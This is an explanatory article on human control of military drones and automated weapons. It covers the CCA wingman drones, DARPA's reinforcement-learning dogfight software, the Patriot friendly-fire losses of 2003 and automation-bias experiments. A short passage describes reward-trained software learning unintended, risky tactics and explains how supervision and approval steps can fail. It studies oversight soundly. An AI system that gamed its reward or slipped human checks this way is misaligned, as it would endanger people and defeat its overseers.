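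The operator still has to receive the picture and pass on what it shows. In an attack with dozens of machines, the person who sees a surrender may be flying a reconnaissance drone while someone else drives the robot carrying explosives, so an order to hold fire has to reach every crew. Taking prisoners is also difficult because a robot cannot search them or dress their wounds. If unusual combat conditions prevent their evacuation, Article 41 requires the captors to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety.

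A remote operator does not guarantee restraint. After the school in Kupiansk collapsed, one Russian soldier crawled out, and an aerial drone killed him. The commander's account, as the New York Times reported it, does not establish whether the soldier was armed, trying to escape or badly hurt. He remained a lawful target if he could still fight and had not surrendered, but the attack was unlawful if his injuries had left him helpless. An investigator would need the drone's video and the pilot's explanation to determine whether it was lawful.

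## Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

A fighter pilot already has an aircraft to fly and has far less time to think than the driver of a slow-moving ground robot, so the US Air Force does not want pilots to steer their uncrewed wingmen. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is buying jet-powered drones that fly themselves. A pilot in a crewed fighter, or a controller elsewhere, gives the drone a task, and its software works out how to do it. The drones will carry extra sensors and missiles into airspace where the Air Force would rather not risk a pilot.

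The first models are the YFQ-42A Vengeance, built by General Atomics, and the YFQ-44A Fury, built by Anduril. The Y marks a prototype and does not appear in the names of production versions.

### From a task to a manoeuvre

Each drone needs two kinds of software. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and holds its course, speed and height, as an autopilot does, while mission software chooses the course. If a pilot orders a drone to search a block of sky, the mission software plans a route and the flight software moves the control surfaces to follow it. Mission software also keeps the drone in formation and works out where to fly to get a good shot at a target.

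The Air Force buys mission software separately from the aircraft. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), six companies can compete for licences over six years, and Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI were the first to start. The Air Force plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force owns the architecture that connects the software to the aircraft, so it can move software from one aircraft model to the other or replace it.

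In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight. The pilot sent broad instructions, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Trevithick (2026) writes in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* that F-22s will be the first fighters to control CCAs from the air.

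A person still decides whether the drones fire. "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons," according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. But in the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, says the drones can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

The two statements are compatible if the pilot approves an attack on one particular aircraft and the software does the rest. Anduril describes the YFQ-44A's first missile shot this way in a statement quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). The software received a target track (a running estimate of a target's position and course), an operator ordered an attack on that target, and the drone fired. But "parameters" could also mean an area of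 sky and a type of aircraft. In that case, the software would pick the individual targets, and the drone would be an autonomous weapon.

### Progress by December 2026

Both drones have flown, fired a missile and gone into production.

| Milestone | YFQ-42A | YFQ-44A |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Production contract | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| First missile shot | November 2026 | July 2026 |
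| Work with crewed fighters | Formation flight with an F-35A and an F-15E, reported in September 2026 | Took orders from an F-22 pilot in October 2026 |

AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* gives the dates of the first flights. D'Urso's *FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35 Lightning II and F-15E Strike Eagle* (2026) describes the YFQ-42A's formation flight as preparation for control from crewed aircraft. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that both drones were due to join an exercise called Emerald Flag in December.

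In the "live fire" tests, each drone fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a "digital target" that existed only as computer data. An Air Force spokesperson said the July missile was also inert (Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026)). General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, stressed that the missile "was tracking the target" (Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026)). This is evidence that the drone could release a missile and pass it usable data, but it does not give a hit rate. Turkish and Australian drones had already fired at real target aircraft in December 2025.

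The YFQ-42A fired its missile from an internal bay, which the YFQ-44A lacks. Rogoway (2026) explains in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that carrying missiles internally helps keep a drone hard to detect on radar. An internal bay does not affect whether the software can identify a target.

One YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, without injuring anyone. Matt Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company had designed the autopilot for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The fault was therefore in the flight software, and the crash is not evidence of how well the mission software makes decisions. FlightGlobal reports that General Atomics had spent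 five years training the YFQ-42A's autonomous software on an older drone, the MQ-20. That training could not expose a mistake in an autopilot built for a different aircraft. The company changed the flight software and resumed flights.

The Air Force has raised the number of CCAs it plans to buy while testing continues. In June it planned to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026), and its long-term goal is about 1,000. It has ordered the aircraft a year before it expects to choose the main program that will direct them.

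### Teaching software to dogfight

The research behind these drones first drew wide attention in August 2020, when DARPA held simulated one-on-one gun fights between programs from eight teams. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds in a simulator. Shield AI later bought Heron and is now one of the three companies competing to supply CCA mission software.

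Heron's program had been trained through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives points for good results and penalties for bad ones. It gradually adjusts its behaviour to raise its average score. Developers decide what earns points instead of writing down how to win a dogfight, and the program may learn something they did not intend.

Suppose a program gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 point for being shot down or colliding. A program that charges head-on wins 70 fights in 100, loses 20 and collides in 10, for an average score of 0.4. A more careful program wins 50, loses 20 and draws 30, for an average of 0.3. Training will favour the charge. If the designers raise the penalty for a collision to 5 points, the charging program's average falls to zero, and training will favour caution. The higher penalty discourages collisions but does not rule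 them out.

The simulated contest suited this kind of learning because the programs had exact data on their opponent's position, and a crash destroyed no aircraft and killed no one. Heron's program often fired head-on at close range, which Air Force safety rules forbid in training because of the risk of collision.

DARPA then moved the research to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. AI first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 flew it in dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. The flights showed that machine-learning software can manoeuvre safely near another aircraft under test conditions, but DARPA did not disclose who won, so they are not evidence that the software fights better than a pilot.

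The engineers supplemented the penalties with two other safeguards. Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, though DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft's control system could also disconnect the AI if the aircraft approached set limits. This automatic safeguard works even if nobody understands why the AI chose a dangerous manoeuvre, but it can only enforce limits on things its sensors can measure, such as height or the load on the wings. A limit that stops the AI from attacking the wrong aircraft is much harder to write.

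To move from simulation to flight, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. A simulator only approximates how air flows over a wing, and real sensors add delays and errors. Reinforcement learning can make such gaps worse because it trains the program to do whatever scores well in the simulator. If the simulated jet turns slightly too tightly at low speed, the program may learn tactics that depend on a turn the real jet cannot make.

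In a later test, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor for finding other aircraft and used its AI to intercept a T-38 jet acting as the enemy, according to a headline Rogoway links to. That test was closer to what a CCA will do, since a CCA will have to find targets as well as outmanoeuvre them. The dogfight results apply only loosely to CCAs, which will mostly fight with missiles at longer range.

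### Measuring trust

Pilots who trust an uncrewed wingman too little keep checking it and end up doing its work, but too much trust lets its errors pass. In 2021 DARPA described an attempt to measure pilots' trust in flight, using a small jet trainer with sensors that recorded the pilot's physical reactions and head movements. The researchers compared how long pilots spent looking outside to check on the software with how long they spent managing the battle on a screen.

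This method measures how much a pilot trusts the machine. To tell whether that trust is justified, researchers also need to know when the machine was right. Suppose software proposes 100 interceptions, 90 of them sound and 10 aimed at the wrong aircraft. One pilot accepts 88 of the sound proposals and two of the bad ones, while another accepts 81 sound and nine bad. Both accept 90 proposals, so they rely on the software equally often, but the second accepts more than four times as many bad ones. A useful trial would therefore count sound proposals rejected and bad ones accepted separately, as experiments on planning aids can also do.

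Trust also depends on more than accuracy. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people judge trustworthiness by whether someone is capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. A targeting system could reliably find and hit vehicles without taking account of the civilians beside them. Another might strike less often because its designers restricted strikes near civilians. A single trust score would hide this difference, and a score based on successful strikes would favour the first system.

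### Handlers instead of users

Wood proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI systems somewhat as handlers treat military dogs. A handler can't see why a dog does what it does, but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that familiarity matters more than transparency for this purpose, and that software that explains its own decisions can mislead people as well as help them.

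The proposal covers the whole life of a system. Handlers would be present while engineers train the software. They would see its mistakes and try to trick it into making more. In the field, they would decide whether using the system is safe and lawful, and they could refuse to use it. Afterwards, they would help investigate failures and have a say in retraining. Wood would hold handlers responsible for what the system does, which he believes would help close the responsibility gap.

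Wood acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Unlike a frightened dog, networked software can repeat one mistake across many aircraft. Jamming or corrupted training data can also cause failures that have no equivalent in a dog. People can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. To address this, Wood suggests pairing each handler with a program and loading it into a replaceable aircraft, so that losing the aircraft does not mean losing the partner.

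The CCA programme already does part of this. Air Force operators have flown trial missions with the YFQ-44A alongside test staff to work out tactics, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. That gives some of them early experience of the drone, though learning to use it is different from watching engineers train its software. The plan to swap mission software between suppliers works against Wood's proposal, because a CCA, unlike a dog, may change its behaviour overnight after an update, and its handler's instincts would be out of date.

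Handlers are also unlikely to learn about rare faults just from flying with the software. If a fault appears once in 1,000 flights, a handler who has flown 100 missions has only about a 10 percent chance of having seen it. In a fleet of 500 drones, each flying once a day, it would appear every two days on average. Handlers would need shared records of failures as well as their own experience to know about most of the faults that matter.

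Wood's argument about responsibility depends on what the handler could have known. Even a pilot who knew the YFQ-42A well could not have sensed the error in its weight calculation before take-off. Blaming the handler for such an error would create a moral crumple zone, so engineers and commanders need to remain answerable for the parts they control.

Wood argues for the proposal but presents no experiment of his own. He notes that pet owners, despite knowing their animals well, are not always better at predicting what they will do. An experiment could largely settle whether familiarity helps pilots. One group of pilots would help to train a program and another would only study its manual. Both would then fly the same simulated missions, with faults planted in the software, and researchers would count the errors each group accepted and the sound proposals it rejected. Repeating the test after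 a software update would show how quickly familiarity becomes outdated.

### How many wingmen per pilot

The Air Force has planned to buy 1,000 CCAs to accompany 500 crewed fighters, according to New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*. That purchasing ratio of two per fighter does not establish how many drones a pilot can manage in combat. The F-22 pilot in October directed only one. Lockheed Martin says in *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* that its touchscreen interface lets one pilot direct several drones, but sending commands to several aircraft is easier than supervising them all in a fight.

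Controls have been one obstacle. In late 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an uncrewed MQ-20. A General Atomics vice president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. In a February 2026 test, a new interface and software running on the F-22 replaced the tablet.

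Better controls shorten each command, but the number of drones a pilot can handle also depends on how often they need attention. A rough estimate of that number is *sT*/*t*, where *s* is the share of the pilot's time left over from flying, *T* is the interval at which each drone needs attention and *t* is how long the pilot spends on it each time. If each drone needs 10 seconds every two minutes on a quiet patrol and the pilot can spare half the time, the pilot can handle six drones. In a fight, each drone might need 10 seconds every 30 seconds, while the pilot can spare only a fifth of the time. The estimate is then 0.6, which means the pilot can't keep up with even one drone.

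These numbers are invented, but they show why a peacetime demonstration is a poor guide to combat. Requests also tend to arrive together, since an enemy formation will appear on every drone's sensors at about the same time. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, expect AI to let each person control more machines by taking over routine work. AI could handle formation flying and search patterns without weakening human control much, but a person who must approve each attack still needs time to examine each target. A second crew member, which the F-15E already has, would help.

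New Atlas described the F-22 pilot in a 2025 test as "on the loop". A pilot could reasonably be on the loop for manoeuvres while remaining in the loop for weapons. The danger is that a pilot with several requests waiting will start approving them without looking, and so be in the loop in name only.

### When the link fails

Pilots can exercise either role only while the drone receives their commands. The Air Force says the operator keeps command and control "at all times", but no one can guarantee that against an enemy who jams radio signals. According to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*, the Air Force still has to test, among other things, how CCAs perform under electronic interference and how they carry on without instructions.

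A drone that loses its link can fly home without a pilot's steering. It is harder to decide what it should do when the operator has approved an attack that it has not yet carried out. If it drops the attack, an enemy can protect aircraft by jamming the link, but if it continues, nobody can correct a mistake. If the drone needs another minute to reach a firing position, a target flying at 900 kilometres an hour will cover 15 kilometres in that time, and its track may cross another aircraft's. If the software confuses the two, the drone could fire at a friendly jet or an airliner that the operator never approved as a target.

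One compromise would be an approval that expires unless the operator renews it. A 10-second limit would leave little time for the situation to change, but even brief jamming could stop an attack. A two-minute limit would make the attack harder to stop by jamming but leave far more to the software. Testers could help set the limit by measuring how often the software confuses crossing tracks as the time since the last contact grows.

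## The Patriot missile battery that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

CCAs have not yet been used in combat, but US Army crews have supervised the highly automated Patriot air-defence system in war since 1991. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Investigators' findings on both losses explain how a crew can supervise a weapon without controlling it.

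### How Patriot engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where, in 2003, two people ran the engagements. The radar tracks each object in the air, and software compares the object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria to classify it as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The battery also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically.

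In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that what happens next depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after a crew member authorises the shot (human in the loop), while in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it (human on the loop). The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with over 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, criticises the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing because it gives operators few points at which to influence its decisions.

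Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders could accept a high risk of error in a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where a target is much easier to misidentify. So when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Patriot's apparent success against them made the Army confident in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports that batteries had come close to firing on friendly aircraft.

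### The loss of the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two RAF Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, reports that a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected the second jet as it began its descent. The battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no answer. The crew launched in self-defence, and the Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard.

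The system misclassified the jet because its criteria were too broad. Programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the jet fit them as it descended to land. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

An IFF reply would have prevented the mistake. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's was not. Investigators thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some such failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the system before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but investigators found no firm evidence that the jet had responded to any query during the mission.

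All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor. However, the codes would not have saved the Tornado if the power failure had disabled its whole IFF system.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Without a data link, they could not see data from other radars and command posts about the aircraft around them. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that Mode 4 was therefore the battery's only means of identifying a friendly aircraft.

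The inquiry puts the crew's decision time at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. They may be counting from different moments. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly and fire early, since hesitating over a real anti-radiation missile could get them killed.

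US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but faulted the rules for letting a battery fire on a friendly aircraft that its software had misclassified. It also criticised the airspace planning. The Tornado had followed the published procedure for returning to base, which had been written without taking the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

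### A second look that failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a chance to check the software's decisions before a battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

| Arrangement | What leads to a launch | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | A crew member authorises the shot | Patriot holds fire |
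| Automatic mode, launchers ready | The software decides to engage a track | Patriot fires |
| Automatic mode, launchers on standby | The software decides to engage, and someone makes a launcher ready | Patriot holds fire |

This arrangement failed on 2 April, when radar interference created a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer overseeing engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The missile's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

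An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

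The extra step did not help because it controlled the launcher rather than the choice of target. Nobody had to confirm that the track was real, or even say that they wanted to fire. The same order could ready the launcher or fire a missile, depending on a setting that the person giving the order might not have had in mind.

A clearer approval step would have prevented that confusion, but it might not have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry says the crew decided to launch, although Hawley links both losses to the automatic mode. Either way, the crew had almost the same evidence as the software: a threatening flight path and no IFF reply.

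A second check is much more useful when it draws on separate information. Suppose software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. A crew with a good picture of the surrounding airspace might catch nine of every ten mistakes, reducing the rate to one in 10,000. A crew that sees only the software's conclusion may catch almost none, so the rate would stay close to one in 1,000.

### Watching a system that is usually right

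Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Hawley counts 11 engagements by US batteries in all, and two of them (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft.

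The same record can make errors look common or very rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500. The US had up to 40 batteries in the war, which lasted about 30 days, for a total of at most 1,200 battery-days. That works out to one such mistake per battery about every 600 days, so most crews would finish the war without seeing one.

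The nine successes were also poor evidence that the software could identify anti-radiation missiles, because all nine were against ballistic missiles. The only launch against a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. A crew that trusted the software because of its overall record would have been relying on its performance at a different task.

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley was pessimistic, because people are bad at watching for rare faults and need time to understand one before they can intervene sensibly. Controlled experiments can measure this kind of over-trust, but the Army's own practices made it worse at Patriot batteries.

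Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and the warnings did not reach the training courses. Crews practised set routines and learned to trust the system without question, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The British inquiry called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", but the US Army's board thought the training standard was too low for such a lethal weapon. Hawley concludes that an automated system is in effect fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained.

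Hawley was not a neutral observer, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Defense Science Board reached a similar diagnosis. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation and its crews' training to trust the software suited heavy missile attacks, not a war with over 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile engaged. It also blamed poor sharing of radar data and the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF, which had done badly in many exercises without anyone finding a lasting fix. Poor identification also endangered the Patriot crews. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

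### What changed

The most immediate change came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force required its own controllers to approve each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. The batteries did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily Iraq sent no more ballistic missiles for them to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

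Other changes addressed the causes more directly. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and modifying the Tornado to give a cockpit warning if its IFF failed. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's actions. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. It also tested new software and a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, intended to give more complete information to the people deciding whether to fire.

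In a 2006 test of these improvements, errors like those of 2003 were still too frequent, according to Hawley. The soldiers in the test had been poorly prepared, which made it hard to judge the new equipment. By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, but it had not made training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar incidents still occurred in tests when crews met situations they had not practised.

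Hawley would keep the automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that insists on approving each interception may be overwhelmed, and people on the ground may die. For similar reasons, US policy exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the special review it requires for other autonomous weapons. Hawley thinks crews need enough expertise to know when to let the software act and when to question it.

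### Friendly fire since 2024

In the best-documented recent case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby US aircraft carrier in December 2024 and narrowly missed another. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, a 152-page Navy investigation found a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Poor training and faulty equipment also contributed to the Patriot losses, but that similarity alone does not mean over-trust in automation was to blame.

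The friendly-fire losses in the 2026 war with Iran are harder to compare with those of 2003. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait near the start of the war. *US F-15E pilot shot down above Iran had survived earlier downing* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a report that attributes the incident to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, not a ground battery. Public accounts do not explain why its pilot fired or whether any software misidentified the American jets.

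Another loss came on 4 December, when a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary finding, announced while its full investigation was still under way, was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident* (Pavithran, 2026) reports that Central Command had not disclosed the sequence of events or confirmed that a missile hit the jet. Iran claimed, without offering evidence, that the United States had attacked its own jet deliberately. Published findings on these 2026 losses neither implicate automation nor rule it out.

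### From written rules to learned ones

The Tornado's loss was easier to explain because programmers had written Patriot's classification criteria by hand. Investigators could compare the jet's flight path with the criteria, see why it matched and recommend narrower ones. A neural network trained on radar tracks has no written criteria for investigators to check. Retraining it to recognise descending jets could also cause new errors elsewhere, as with software retrained to spot disguised trucks.

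A learned classifier might still do better than the 2003 software, because it could learn differences between a jet and a missile that no programmer had specified. But it would need many examples, probably simulated, of awkward cases such as a friendly jet with a broken IFF system descending towards a battery. Radar interference could cause errors in either kind of software, since both depend on radar data.

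Crews supervising AI weapons would face almost the same difficulties, because these come from short deadlines, missing information and long periods without errors. Better software could make supervision harder. If it made a tenth as many mistakes, a battery would go about 6,000 days between wrongful launches instead of 600. Fewer friendly aircrew would die, but soldiers would have less experience of catching the remaining errors. They would have to get that experience in training. The Defense Science Board recommended confusing exercises that include surprises.

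## Experiments in which people decide with a machine's advice

Experimenters can give similar people the same problem with and without a machine's advice, or deliberately give them bad advice, and compare their decisions. Investigators of a wartime accident cannot rerun the engagement with the same crew and no software, so they have difficulty distinguishing over-trust from poor training or missing data. The US Air Force's trials suggest that software can produce workable military plans much faster than people. Other experiments test whether people notice when the advice is wrong, and the results range from heavy deference to almost complete disregard.

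### The DASH trials

In 2025 the Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants included battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), an Air Force release carried by MilitarySpot, reports that the first trial, in April, led to faster and better decisions.

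In DASH 2, in July, crews had to choose the best available weapon for each target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, six companies and one military team watched crews work unaided, built software to help them, and then compared crews with and without it. DASH 3, in September, added Canadian and British participants, and crews had the harder task of planning whole courses of action, such as an airstrike, a new base for aircraft whose base was damaged, or the defence of a disabled Navy ship.

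The DASH 2 figures below come from a general's account in The War Zone's article *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The DASH 3 figures come from Henley's official report, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| Trial | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options |
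| DASH 3: plan a course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, 97% of the best tool's plans workable |

The software in DASH 2 was fast but no more accurate than people. The general, Robert Claude, said some of its options would not have worked. One kind of error was proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The department says a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent.

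The 97 percent in DASH 3 is more impressive but needs several qualifications, many of them from Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026), he says that the organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, allowed an hour and deliberately put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Unclassified stand-ins replaced the networks and data that the crews normally use, and staff introduced the effects of bad weather by hand.

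People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. People often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, while the best software retained all of it. But the company behind the winning tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the text so that its software could use them. The Air Force itself scored the plans, and it is unclear whether the judges knew which ones came from software. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

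Even taken at face value, these scores measure the quality of the advice, not of the decisions people make with it. About three in 100 of the best tool's plans were unworkable, and the published results do not show how many of those a battle manager would have caught. One American participant said her trust grew as she saw that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Growing trust is useful if people also learn to recognise where the outputs fall short.

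### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to bad advice from a robot. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

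In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time when a robot disagreed with them. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so 67 percent of the time. In the rounds where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. Almost nobody changed an answer when the robot agreed, so the loss of accuracy over all rounds was about half as large. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect.

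Some of this deference was reasonable, because a person who is unsure should often follow a better-informed adviser. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and the online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was skilled, even though its introduction had warned them that it could be wrong. They never learned which answers were correct, so they could not discover that the advice was worthless.

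The task mainly tested memory, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to reproduce real target identification. The participants were not selected for military experience. The results are strongest as evidence about people who must make a grave decision with little information.

### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the suggestion to either an AI or a human analyst.

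People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. Participants with the lowest scores changed their answers 20 percent of the time when given AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16 percent among those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

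These percentages understate how often people changed their answer when the advice contradicted it. If half the suggestions matched the participant's first answer, a rate of 25 percent over all rounds could mean that people switched in about half of the rounds where the advice differed, which is not far below the rates Holbrook and colleagues found. The top of the curve is less certain, since only 25 participants answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly. Participants also got only 53 percent right in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

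### Soldiers and cadets

More recent experiments with military participants found less deference. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

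Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study. The result is evidence against the idea that soldiers trust software just because it is software. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a bad recommendation, because the study compares trust in software with trust in human officers. If participants trusted both too much, and the officers slightly more, the result would look the same.

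Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes directly by giving the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong in those rounds, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent. Their headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower, apparently because the totals include rounds in which the advice was right.

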